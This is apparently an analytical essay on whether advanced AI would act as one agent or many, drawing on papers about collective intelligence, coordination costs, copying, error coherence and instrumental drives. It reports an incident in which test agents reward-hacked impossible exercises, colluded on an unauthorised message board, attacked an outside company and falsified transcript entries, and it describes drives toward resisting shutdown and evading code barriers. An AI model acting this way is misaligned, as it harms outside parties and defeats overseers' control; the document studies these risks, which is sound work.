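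The Microsoft economist Glen Weyl thinks superintelligence already exists in markets, democracies, corporations and religious communities, according to the Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here* (2025). This is a lower bar than the definition of ASI given earlier. That definition requires an AI system to outperform large groups of human experts, whereas a corporation is usually a large group of humans itself.

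In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo reach a similar conclusion from research on scientific discovery. They are optimistic about building ASI but expect the deepest breakthroughs to come from diverse teams of AI agents. They rely partly on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. It shows that, under certain conditions, a group of problem-solvers with varied methods can be expected to beat a group of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers tend to get stuck in the same places.

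For example, most researchers blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid for decades, and one influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters continued to suspect a bacterial infection, and by 1984 they had decisive evidence. A more uniform research community might have permanently abandoned the correct explanation.

Copies of one model are badly placed to catch each other's mistakes. If the model's training data has a gap about some chemical interaction, its copies will usually have the same gap, and so will the model when someone tells it to criticise its own answer. Singer and Garzino Demo suggest three ways to get more variety: adding randomness to each copy's output, giving copies different roles, or building the agents from different data and designs. They expect the last to do most to stop the agents from making the same mistakes.

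In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Holme calls Evans and his colleagues his role models but questions their forecast because groups can also be collectively stupid. He cites the falling returns to academic research as a sign that collective intelligence does not keep growing with numbers. Intelligence and stupidity might now roughly cancel out, in which case neither people nor AI agents trained on their knowledge would get much further. Holme says nobody knows which account is true. He also thinks people should stop arguing from analogies with human society, because developers may soon optimise AI in ways that make it much less like us. This is a problem for the argument from Sumerian scribes, and for any argument that AI collectives must fall apart because human ones do.

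### What a group can do and what it pursues

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes emergent capabilities, which no member of a group has alone, from emergent goals, which belong to the group as a whole. Either can appear without the other. For example, a market may price wheat better than any of its traders without having a goal of its own. A platoon can carry out a shared plan without being smarter than its officer.

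Nearly all the evidence for plural intelligence is about capabilities rather than unity. Weyl thinks collective action depends on common knowledge, meaning that people know what others believe as well as what they believe themselves. Propaganda can destroy this common knowledge, leaving a society of well-informed people less able to act together. So a superintelligence in Weyl's sense may be unable to act as one.

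*A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* (2020) skips over this distinction. It argues that nobody can acquire knowledge without social interaction, and concludes that a singleton should not be a serious concern. The conclusion doesn't follow. A hermit learned to speak from other people and can still act alone. A model trained on the writing of millions of people has had a great deal of contact with other minds, and its copies can go on learning from one another. Bostrom's singleton can also contain any number of minds.

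Evans and colleagues even supply counterexamples. They write that a corporation or state acts with a collective agency that no member can fully control. They also describe agents that copy themselves, give each copy part of a task and then recombine the results, but one very large agent could work the same way. They compare AI with the major transitions in evolution, in several of which separate organisms became parts of a larger one, as single cells did in the ancestors of animals. If AI followed that path, many agents might become one individual.

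*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns that several simple AI systems might accidentally form a "super-agent" with capabilities and goals unlike those of any member. The number of minds involved may hardly matter to those they threaten. *AGIs as collectives* points out that no single human was intelligent enough to take over the world from the chimpanzees, but millions of humans with a shared culture were.

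Singer and Garzino Demo's argument is also compatible with a unified agent. They recommend, among other structures, a hierarchy in which a lead agent splits up a problem, gives the pieces to specialists and settles conflicts between them. Such a system would be diverse inside but could still follow one plan. They warn that a cautious lead agent might suppress a wild idea that a separate group would have pursued, so a centrally directed system may discover less than a loose community with the same hardware. They don't estimate how much less, and a system with far more hardware than its rivals might be able to tolerate the loss.

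### Five tests of unity

People who call a group "one being" may be using any of five tests. The table applies them to a person, a firm, an ant colony and a million instances of one AI model.

| Test | Person | Firm | Ant colony | A million instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, exactly |
| Shared memory | Mostly | Partly | A little | Only if engineers add it |
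| Shared goals | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Depends on the goals |
| Central command | Partly | Yes | No | Optional |
| Common fate | Yes | Partly | Mostly | In some respects |

**Shared weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which largely determine how it responds to an input. The nearest human equivalent is the wiring of the brain. A person has one brain, a firm's employees have many different ones, and worker ants in a colony fall somewhere in between because they are often sisters with many genes in common. Instances of one model have identical weights, but this is weak evidence that they are one being, since two instances of the same chatbot could be helping opposite sides of the same lawsuit.

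Whether many copies count as one being depends partly on how much memory they share. A person can usually use in the afternoon what she learned in the morning. A firm shares knowledge through files and meetings, though much of what one employee knows never reaches the others. Ants' scent trails hold information about food that no single ant has. Instances of a model all start with what it learned in training, but each has its own working memory, so information that one instance picks up in a conversation reaches the others only if engineers have built a way to pass it on. Speed matters too, since a group that pools its discoveries every second is much closer to a single mind than one that does so every month.

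**Shared goals.** Even one person can have conflicting desires, such as wanting both to smoke and to quit. A firm has to pay its employees because most of them would otherwise do something else. Worker ants mostly do not reproduce, so their genes reach the next generation through the queen's offspring, which gives the workers a strong common interest.

AI instances are a less obvious case. Identical weights give them identical tendencies, but a goal can refer to whoever has it. If someone made an exact copy of a selfish man, both men would want the same house, each for himself. Similarly, two instances that each aim to keep themselves running are rivals for the last available chip, while two that aim to make the same company rich are allies. Agents share goals, as the term is used here, only if they rank possible outcomes in the same order. Exact copying guarantees this for goals about the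 world but not for goals about oneself. Users also direct much of what today's instances do, so a million instances may be working on a million unrelated tasks.

Central command is not necessary for acting as one. A person can make deliberate decisions even though no single brain cell is in charge. An ant colony has no commander, since the queen lays eggs and gives no orders, yet *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites ant colonies that build bridges and face larger predators. Central command is also not sufficient, because subordinates can ignore orders, as they can in a firm with a chief executive.

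**Common fate.** When a person's heart stops, the rest of the body dies too. When a firm goes bankrupt, its employees look for other jobs, which is one reason they may put their own interests first. Most worker ants have no future outside their colony. An operator can shut down one AI instance without affecting the others, so in that respect their fates are separate. But one hidden flaw in their shared weights could disable all of them together.

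Even a person does not clearly pass every test, and an ant colony fails one outright, so being "one" is a matter of degree. For the displacement scenario, shared goals matter most, along with enough communication to act on them. The instances do not need to share a single consciousness. An opponent could test how unified they are by trying to turn some against the rest. This can work against a firm, since a rival can hire away its best engineers, but not against an ant colony, since nobody can bribe a worker ant to join another colony. Whether anyone could bribe an AI instance depends on whether it has goals for itself.

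### Signal delay and central control

Distance limits how closely the parts of a large system can coordinate. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal takes about 0.1 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth, some 20,000 kilometres away. A radio signal to Mars takes about 3 to 22 minutes, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits.

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token counts here as one step of thought. The table shows how many steps an instance takes while a message travels one way.

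| Destination | One-way delay | Steps at 100 tokens a second | Steps at 10,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far side of the Earth | 0.1 seconds | 10 | 1,000 |
| Mars at its nearest | 3 minutes | 18,000 | 1.8 million |
| Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | 132,000 | 13.2 million |

Asking a question and getting the answer takes twice as long as sending a one-way message. If the answer comes from the far side of the Earth, the slower instance could write one sentence while it waits, and the faster one several pages. If it comes from Mars at its farthest, the slower one could write two full-length novels.

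Faster thinking makes the problem worse because a signal has less time to travel during each step. At 100 tokens a second, a signal can cover 2,000 kilometres of fibre in one step, but at 10,000 tokens a second it can cover only 20. If the parts of a system running at the higher speed had to agree on every step, they would all have to fit inside a city. A mind spread across the planet could not have a single, tightly connected stream of thought at that speed.

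However, an agent does not need to agree with itself on every step. Central control can work when instructions arrive well before they go out of date. On Earth, a delay of a fifth of a second would hardly affect central control of mines, factories or construction, though it could matter in a fight between computer programs. A centre on Earth could set production targets for Mars but could not handle an emergency there, so local instances would need permission to act alone. European empires ran distant colonies by letters that took months to arrive, although some colonies eventually broke away.

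Unlike a colonial governor, a distant copy has the same weights as the centre, so it can work out what the centre would probably have ordered. It will mostly be wrong only where the two have different information. This helps prevent honest mistakes, but it does not stop a copy that has come to pursue a different goal.

A centre also has to keep track of what every instance is doing. If a million instances each write 100 tokens a second, together they produce 100 million tokens a second, which is probably far too much for any one instance to read. If each supervisor can follow 100 subordinates, then 10,000 supervisors can watch the million workers, another 100 can watch those supervisors, and one more can watch the 100. This adds only about 1 per cent to the number of instances. The main drawback is that supervisors at each layer have to summarise what they saw, and a summary may leave out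 an important fact.

### Why a large agent might split

The most sweeping argument against a stable single agent is Wolf Tivy's essay *God Hates Singletons* (2023), in the magazine Palladium. Tivy accepts that AI may become vastly more capable than human civilisation. He denies that any agent could hold itself together at that scale, for four reasons:

- Success changes the world until the agent's values no longer clearly apply to it. Americans value liberty, for example, but he thinks the word has lost the clear meaning it had in the 18th century.
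- A large agent needs specialised parts, and those parts become factions. Intelligence agencies, military branches and industries all have their own politics, and he thinks their practical incentives conflict even when they agree on ultimate values.
- An agent that rules the world has no outside enemy to unite its factions, so they compete with one another for power.
- Results in logic, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, seem to prevent any consistent system from fully modelling its own consequences. Researchers who hoped to design an agent with provably stable values have given up.

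The point about values concerns change, which does not by itself split an agent. If an agent's copies all revised their idea of liberty in the same way, they would still be one agent. That agent would be a bad guardian of its makers' values, which is Tivy's main concern, but the displacement scenario does not require its values to stay constant.

The argument from logic is the weakest of the four. Gödel's theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself, but an agent can be stable in practice without a proof. Banks keep their ledgers consistent across continents even though questions about the foundations of mathematics remain open. Researchers have used Löb's theorem, another result on Tivy's list, to design simple programs that read each other's source code and provably cooperate.

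His argument about factions is much better. Suppose one group of instances runs power stations, another runs chip factories, and both need the same steel. If developers keep training each group on its own output, each may come to value that output for its own sake. The groups would then be real rivals, even though they began as exact copies.

Small differences can also grow. If one instance in a million came to favour its own copying, and its descendants multiplied 1 per cent faster each day than the rest, they would make up half the population after about 1,390 days, or less than four years. Goals can drift this way without any coordination among the instances if nobody checks the copying. Controlling which instances get copied may therefore matter more to a large agent than controlling what each instance thinks.

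Even if Tivy is right, people would have little reason to feel safe. He expects the split to come when an agent tries to become a singleton, which may be too late for everyone else. He also says the future he describes may be "incompatible with natural humanity", as new forms of artificial life struggle with one another indefinitely.

### What exact copying changes

Tivy draws his evidence from human minds and states, neither of which can copy its members. Engineers can copy an AI and, as Genewein and colleagues point out, save, stop and restore its instances at will. A large agent could replace every instance with a fresh copy of a trusted original each night. A mutant that multiplied 1 per cent faster would then have one day to spread instead of four years. The agent could also confirm that two copies were identical by comparing short digital fingerprints of their weights, which no government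 can do with its officials.

Restoring a copy throws away what it has learned since the last save, so an agent that wants both stability and learning has to share lessons among its instances. If the instances are alike, they can do this directly. Each one computes how its weights should change based on its experience, and the system averages those changes and applies the result to every instance. If one instance in a million had drifted, it would usually have little effect on the average. Genewein and colleagues caution that watching a record of someone else's decisions can be insufficient for learning to make good decisions oneself.

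None of these methods guarantees shared goals. A fingerprint shows that two sets of weights match, but not what goals they will produce in a new situation. If the trusted original has a flaw, nightly copying spreads it to every copy. Copying is much better at keeping the copies from diverging than at preventing them all from going wrong together.

Genewein and colleagues suggest, as one speculative possibility among several, that copying and shared learning could eventually produce "one or more" of the "super-collectives" mentioned earlier. They compare these to the Borg, the *Star Trek* civilisation whose members are all linked in one collective. If there were several super-collectives, each might act as a single agent and still have rivals of its own size.

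### Economies of scale among copies

Large organisations can spread fixed costs over more output, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. At some size, this coordination cost cancels the advantage of growing further. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, uses this to explain why a single firm doesn't take over each industry, or even the whole economy.

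Much of that cost comes from differences in what people want. Managers have to monitor workers who would rather be doing something else, employees spend effort on looking good, and people miss useful deals because they cannot trust one another. Dai argues that a company whose workers were all AGIs that did what the chief executive intended would avoid almost all of these costs. It could grow far larger than any human firm. He sees no reason, on grounds of efficiency alone, why copies of one AGI should not run everything. A country that put its whole economy under one AGI might outcompete countries that refused to. (He had already suggested, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, that even different AIs might merge into one agent.)

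A simple model shows how much depends on the costs that remain. Suppose that each worker produces 100 units and that every pair of workers costs 0.1 units to coordinate. Total output less coordination costs is then roughly

100n − 0.05n²,

where n is the number of workers. It peaks at 1,000 workers, and adding more makes the firm worse off. If copying removes 90 per cent of the cost of each pair, the best size rises to 10,000. To reach a million, the cost of each pair would have to fall to a thousandth of its original level. The model exaggerates the problem, because nobody in a large firm deals with everyone else. Still, it shows that a firm of copies could be much bigger than a human firm and still have a limit.

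Some coordination problems would remain even if every copy wanted exactly the same thing. Messages would still take time, supervisors would still have to summarise, and somebody would still have to decide which factory gets the steel. Singer and Garzino Demo also give a reason to doubt that copies of one AGI should run everything, since an economy run by one model would have that model's blind spots everywhere. But they also strengthen Dai's case. They think disagreement among AI agents would do far less harm than disagreement among people, because it causes no personal friction and many agents can explore different approaches in parallel. A large agent could therefore keep some variety with less of the harm that disagreement causes among people.

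Dai's argument does not show that only one such agent would exist. If several countries had equally good AGIs, each could reorganise its economy in the same way, and none would gain on the others. His argument also depends on the copies having a common aim. Loyalty to one chief executive would give them that, as would any other goal that refers to the same thing for all of them. If each copy looked after its own interests instead, most of the old costs would return.

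### Does a single agent have to fail eventually?

Another objection is that a lone agent cannot last, because a single disaster could end it. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) states the mathematical idea behind this objection, that anyone who keeps taking a small risk of total ruin will eventually be ruined, with probability 1. If each exposure carries a risk of one in ten thousand, the chance of surviving 10,000 exposures is about 37 per cent, and for 50,000 it is less than 1 per cent.

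The result assumes that the risk does not shrink. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, shows what happens when it does. He imagines some data on a hard drive that has a 50 per cent chance of failing in any year. The owner adds one more drive each year, keeps the drives in separate places, and rebuilds any that fail, so the data disappear only if all the drives fail in the same year. The chance of getting through the first year is 50 per cent, then 75 per cent for the second, 87.5 per cent for the third, and so on. The probability of surviving forever is the product of all these numbers:

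½ × ¾ × ⅞ × ¹⁵⁄₁₆ × … ≈ 0.289

The data therefore have a 29 per cent chance of lasting forever, even though every drive is unreliable and the owner adds only one a year. An agent with redundant parts could benefit in the same way, so the mathematics of ruin does not rule out its lasting forever.

But Eubanks warns that the calculation works only if the drives fail independently. If a comet has even a tiny constant chance each year of destroying them all, the probability of lasting forever falls back to zero. Spreading its computers over several continents or planets would protect an AI against fires and comets, but not against a mistake that every copy makes.

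Eubanks describes a game that shows the difference. In each round, a player can act or wait. Acting in a safe round extends the player's life, and acting in a deadly round ends it. Suppose every odd-numbered round has been safe so far, but round 999 is deadly. A million identical players who have learned to act in every odd-numbered round will all die in round 999. In a varied population most might die too, but the few who happened to wait would survive and multiply.

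To be both long-lived and unified, an agent therefore needs parts that make different mistakes but share goals. This is possible, since two engineers can want the same bridge and still disagree about how to build it. But developers who make the parts different enough to avoid shared errors may also make their goals different.

The displacement scenario does not require an agent that lasts forever. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of ruin each year would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving 50 years.

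## Experiments and incidents: do today's AI systems act as one agent or many?

Researchers can compare these arguments about unity with what today's AI systems do. Some of their evidence comes from inside a single instance.

### Voices inside one chain of reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers make such models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its final answer is right. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, found that these chains often read like a conversation between people who disagree. (Evans and Agüera y Arcas, whose essay on plural intelligence draws on this result, are among the authors.)

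Researchers gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science and logic to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several ordinary language models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read each model's chain of reasoning and counted four behaviours: asking a question and answering it, switching to another point of view, setting two views against each other, and reconciling them. DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to switch viewpoint. For QwQ-32B, the gaps were 46 and 38 points. These figures are adjusted for the reasoning models' longer chains. DeepSeek-R1 also showed more of this behaviour on harder problems.

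Gemini also estimated how many voices each chain contained. In one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions. Kim, Lai and colleagues tested it on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates correlated closely with the true number of speakers (0.86), and in debates with four speakers it matched 69 per cent of the words to the right person. Its accuracy on human debates doesn't prove that a model's chain of reasoning contains separate speakers.

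To test whether the dialogue helps, the researchers found a pattern inside a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that becomes active on conversational words such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model worked on arithmetic puzzles. Each puzzle requires combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent.

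When they weakened the same pattern, accuracy fell only to 23.8 per cent, a smaller drop than would be expected if the model's normal performance depended on internal debate. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its results and abandon bad approaches more often, as a careful person working alone would. The researchers estimate that these behaviours account for a little over a fifth of the effect.

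In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model on the puzzles and rewarded it almost entirely for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and its reasoning came to include more questions to itself and more objections, although this was not rewarded. Models first trained on example dialogues learned faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. After 40 training steps, the dialogue models were 38 per cent accurate and the monologue models 28 per cent. With a second small model, the gap had widened by step 150, to 40 per cent against 18.

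Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether such a chain is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), takes the result as a sign that models must represent other perspectives, or even other minds, to solve hard problems. But a model that represents another mind does not necessarily contain a second agent, just as a novelist who writes a quarrel between two characters is still one person.

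The tests of unity in the previous section also suggest that the voices in a chain belong to one agent. They share the same weights, working memory and final answer, and they all stop together. None of them can hide anything from the others or gain anything at their expense. The experiment supports the view that varied perspectives improve reasoning, but it weakens the inference that intelligence must be spread over many agents, because a single instance can apparently supply some of that variety itself.

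### Single agents against teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, also count a model that reflects on its own work as one agent. They compared such agents with teams of up to four, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tried four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work alone and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
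- In a debating team, every agent exchanges messages with every other.
- A coordinated team has a lead agent that hands out the work and checks the results.
- A mixed team has a lead agent but also lets the others talk to one another.

The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Task | One agent | Coordinated team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 63 (coordinated) |
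| Web research | 32 | 32 | 35 (debating) |
| Office work | 63 | 62 | 66 (debating) |
| Command-line work | 34 | 28 | 35 (independent) |
| Repairing software | 52 | 51 | 51 (mixed) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 35 (mixed) |

Teams helped most when the work divided naturally into parts. For a question about a company merger, one agent could read the regulatory news while another went through the filings and a third assessed the effect on the company's operations. The lead agent then combined their findings.

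Teams of agents did worst in the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the one before. The independent teams scored only 17 per cent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, although looking it up takes no time, and another to check the supplies, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent, which crafted the wall, did necessary work.

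Across all the tasks and types of team, using a team made almost no difference on average (a loss of 0.3 per cent), but the effect varied enormously. The one- and two-point differences in software repair and command-line work mean little, because each of those tests used only 20 tasks.

The comparison between single agents and teams is fair only to the extent that their budgets were equal. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that Kim, Gu and colleagues matched the average amount of reasoning and the maximum number of steps, but describe no hard limit that would stop an attempt once it had used up its budget. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, against 27.7 for coordinated teams. If some teams exceeded their budgets, their gain in financial analysis is less certain and their failure in Minecraft is even more striking. The newer study sets a strict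 limit and counts the messages between team members towards it. It does not count the text that agents read, because in a pilot a single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, and counting those would mostly have penalised teams for giving every member the same instructions.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The rule is rough, and the office work in the table is an exception. The full statistical model behind the rule explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in new cases, although it picks the best arrangement 87 per cent of the time.

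The rule is hard to extend to an ASI. Stronger models will score above 45 per cent on more of today's tasks, so teams may stop helping with those. But people would also give an ASI much harder tasks, on which a single instance might still fail most of the time and a team might help again. Experiments with at most four agents, run on models that are now outdated, cannot settle how a million instances should divide their work.

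*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) compares giving a fixed amount of computation to one agent that thinks for longer with dividing it among many agents that each think less. The better choice depends on how quickly a single agent improves with extra computation. If ten times as much makes it only slightly better, most of the computation would probably be better used by a team, but if the agent keeps improving steeply, dividing the computation wastes it.

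Another 2026 study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested larger teams of agents on building applications. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members and then rose, while total token use kept climbing. These figures don't measure the quality of the applications, but the pattern resembles the simple model of a firm in the previous section, in which coordination costs eventually outweigh the benefit of another worker.

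This overhead also bears on Dai's argument that AGI copies with a common aim would avoid most of the overhead of coordination. The agents in these experiments were working on the same assignment, so selfishness can hardly explain why they had so much of it. Kim, Gu and colleagues point to memory instead. A single agent can use its whole history, whereas a team has to compress what each member knows into messages and loses some of it. Common goals do not prevent that loss, though better ways of sharing memory might.

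### Consistent errors and random errors

Even a single instance might be too erratic to follow a plan for long. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong goal or because they do something different each time. They run a model at least 30 times on the same task and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

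Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual runs differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 when every run goes wrong in the same way, and it approaches 1 when mistakes rarely repeat.

For programming tasks, each test is scored 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose three models each make ten attempts at a task with two tests. Model A always passes the first test and fails the second. Model B passes each test in five attempts, and Model C passes each test in nine.

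| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For Model B, the average result on each test is 0.5, so bias² is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, and the other 0.25 is variance. A and B fail equally often, but only A has a stable, predictable fault.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could explain part of this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate.

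Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were slightly more random or about the same. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias (consistent error) fell faster than their variance (random error). They seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

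Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a harmful goal. That would make the displacement scenario less likely, because it requires a system that can stick to one plan through a very long series of actions.

One reason to be cautious about this conclusion is that Model C, the best of the three models in the table, is also the most incoherent. Error-incoherence is a share of the errors, so it can rise while total errors fall. A system that makes few mistakes, nearly all of them random, might carry out a long plan very well.

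The measure also compares separate runs, and a model can act consistently within a run that differs from the others. If a model deliberately sabotaged one task in a hundred and did the rest correctly, its error-incoherence would be 99 per cent on a test that it failed only through sabotage, even if it planned the sabotage carefully from beginning to end.

Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the models' training rewarded roughly what people wanted. They worry that if training rewarded the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models became more capable, because greater ability would remove the other kinds of error. They also did not investigate why incoherence grows with longer reasoning, so there is no known mechanism that would extend the trend to an ASI.

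Many copies may also be more consistent than one. When the researchers averaged the answers of several runs of o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of runs, while bias stayed the same. Averaging 32 runs would cut Model B's variance from 0.25 to about 0.008, but it would not correct mistakes that all the runs share. Averaging works less well for actions in the world, because some of them, such as cutting a cable, can't be undone. However, a group of instances could still compare plans before any of them acted.

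### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examine the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), mainly covers 7 to 13 July.

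On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. The agents ran on several models, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main one was an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible, and the agents given those began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed signs of other agents in an internal service they all used, and one set up a message board there.

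More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it and posted over 70,000 messages and files. They could produce the expected answers without doing the exercises, but they believed that an automatic scorer would check how they got those answers, so one trick that fooled the scorer would have helped them all. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had apparently never implemented the check they were trying to defeat.

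No human organised this. One agent became an important coordinator and sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originally came from this coordinator. The agents also developed signals for claiming a task or telling others to stop. They still sometimes got in each other's way, and some of the cooperation broke down into conflict. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, but they are unsure how much of the coordination was useful rather than a distraction. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the week studied.

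Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt, so that others could learn from the result. A unified collective would need this kind of behaviour, but the sacrifice was often small. Recruiters looked for agents that had little of their budget left, and one of these agents was told in a message that it had no score left to lose. One agent's success also took nothing away from the others. The incident was therefore a much easier test of common purpose than a contest in which two copies both need the last available chip.

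About 500 of the agents on the board did not join the attack, but the timing suggests that they were not a large group of dissenters. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined, so at most about 53 of them stayed out. The other 450 or so were outside this group. Some may have finished before the attack began or arrived as it was ending, and the totals cannot show how many refused.

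At least one agent called the attack malicious in its reasoning and took no part, according to a case quoted by a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. Many of the agents that joined had also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected it to help the group's research and because they generally tended to help their "peers". The agents ran on several models, so the refusal could reflect different weights, or only differences in what the agent had read.

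The tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched did not become one agent either. Only those that found the board could cooperate through it, so most never belonged to this collective. Having similar weights was not enough without a way to communicate. The group was also short-lived. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at about the same time, including all the central coordinators of the attack the investigators had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The investigators don't know why the agents stopped.

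The evidence has gaps. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. Many were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had made false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though all those that the investigators noticed were small tests. The investigators could not run the main model to see whether it would behave the same way again. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free computing credits and could remove non-public information from their report.

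The incident also does not show that copies cooperate by nature. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI has said that its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. If cooperation helped them earn rewards there, training would have strengthened it. A developer could try to train the habit out of a later system, or strengthen it again by accident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. That is OpenAI's own assessment, and it concerns agents that left a readable record of their plans, which an ASI might not do.

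## Theory of motives: why a dominant system might absorb, remove, trade with or spare others

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in mainly because they thought it would help them score well on their exercises. Philosophers call a goal like breaking in instrumental, because the agent pursues it only to serve a final goal, which it wants for its own sake. According to most theories about why an ASI might displace others, very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones.

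### From chess to resources

The computer scientist Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, makes the argument with a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. If it is intelligent enough, he says, it will do the following:

1. It will improve itself, because a better algorithm helps in every later game. If its makers block access to its own code, it will treat the barrier as one more problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do the work.
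2. It will protect its goal. A robot that came to prefer some other game would win less chess, which is a disaster by its present standards.
3. It will stop people from switching it off, since it wins no games while it is off.
4. It will gather space, time, energy and matter, because these let it play more and better chess. Nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care who loses them.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, calls these tendencies drives, which it defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A careful designer could therefore, in principle, remove one.

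He also expects a self-improving system to make its preferences consistent. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles until it ran out of money, and rivals could exploit this inconsistency. But Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent that expects no such rivals loses little by staying inconsistent. A real ASI might therefore be less single-minded than the chess robot.

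Bostrom puts the general argument as two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might want only to calculate the digits of pi, and its intelligence would not make it kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list of these aims is close to Omohundro's: survival, stable goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

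Even a modest goal might lead to unlimited growth. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check the count over and over without end. He adds that this happens only if using extra resources has no downside the agent cares about. If each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the doubt after nine checks is one in a billion. The agent would stop there if it cared even a billionth as much about the trouble of each check as about its paperclips.

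Bostrom names other exceptions. Expansion may be a waste of effort for an agent that cannot easily gather and use resources. An agent with rivals of similar power may find that they have already taken everything within reach, and he says that nobody fully understands how such rivalry changes the argument. His clearest case for unlimited expansion is a superintelligent singleton, so the motive is best established for a system that is already dominant.

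Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply this reasoning to the AI that companies are building now. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they make two central claims: for almost any problem, something else would work more efficiently than humans, and an AI will probably lack even a slight concern for people. If both are true, a system that put the world's resources to its own use would have no reason to leave people what they need to live.

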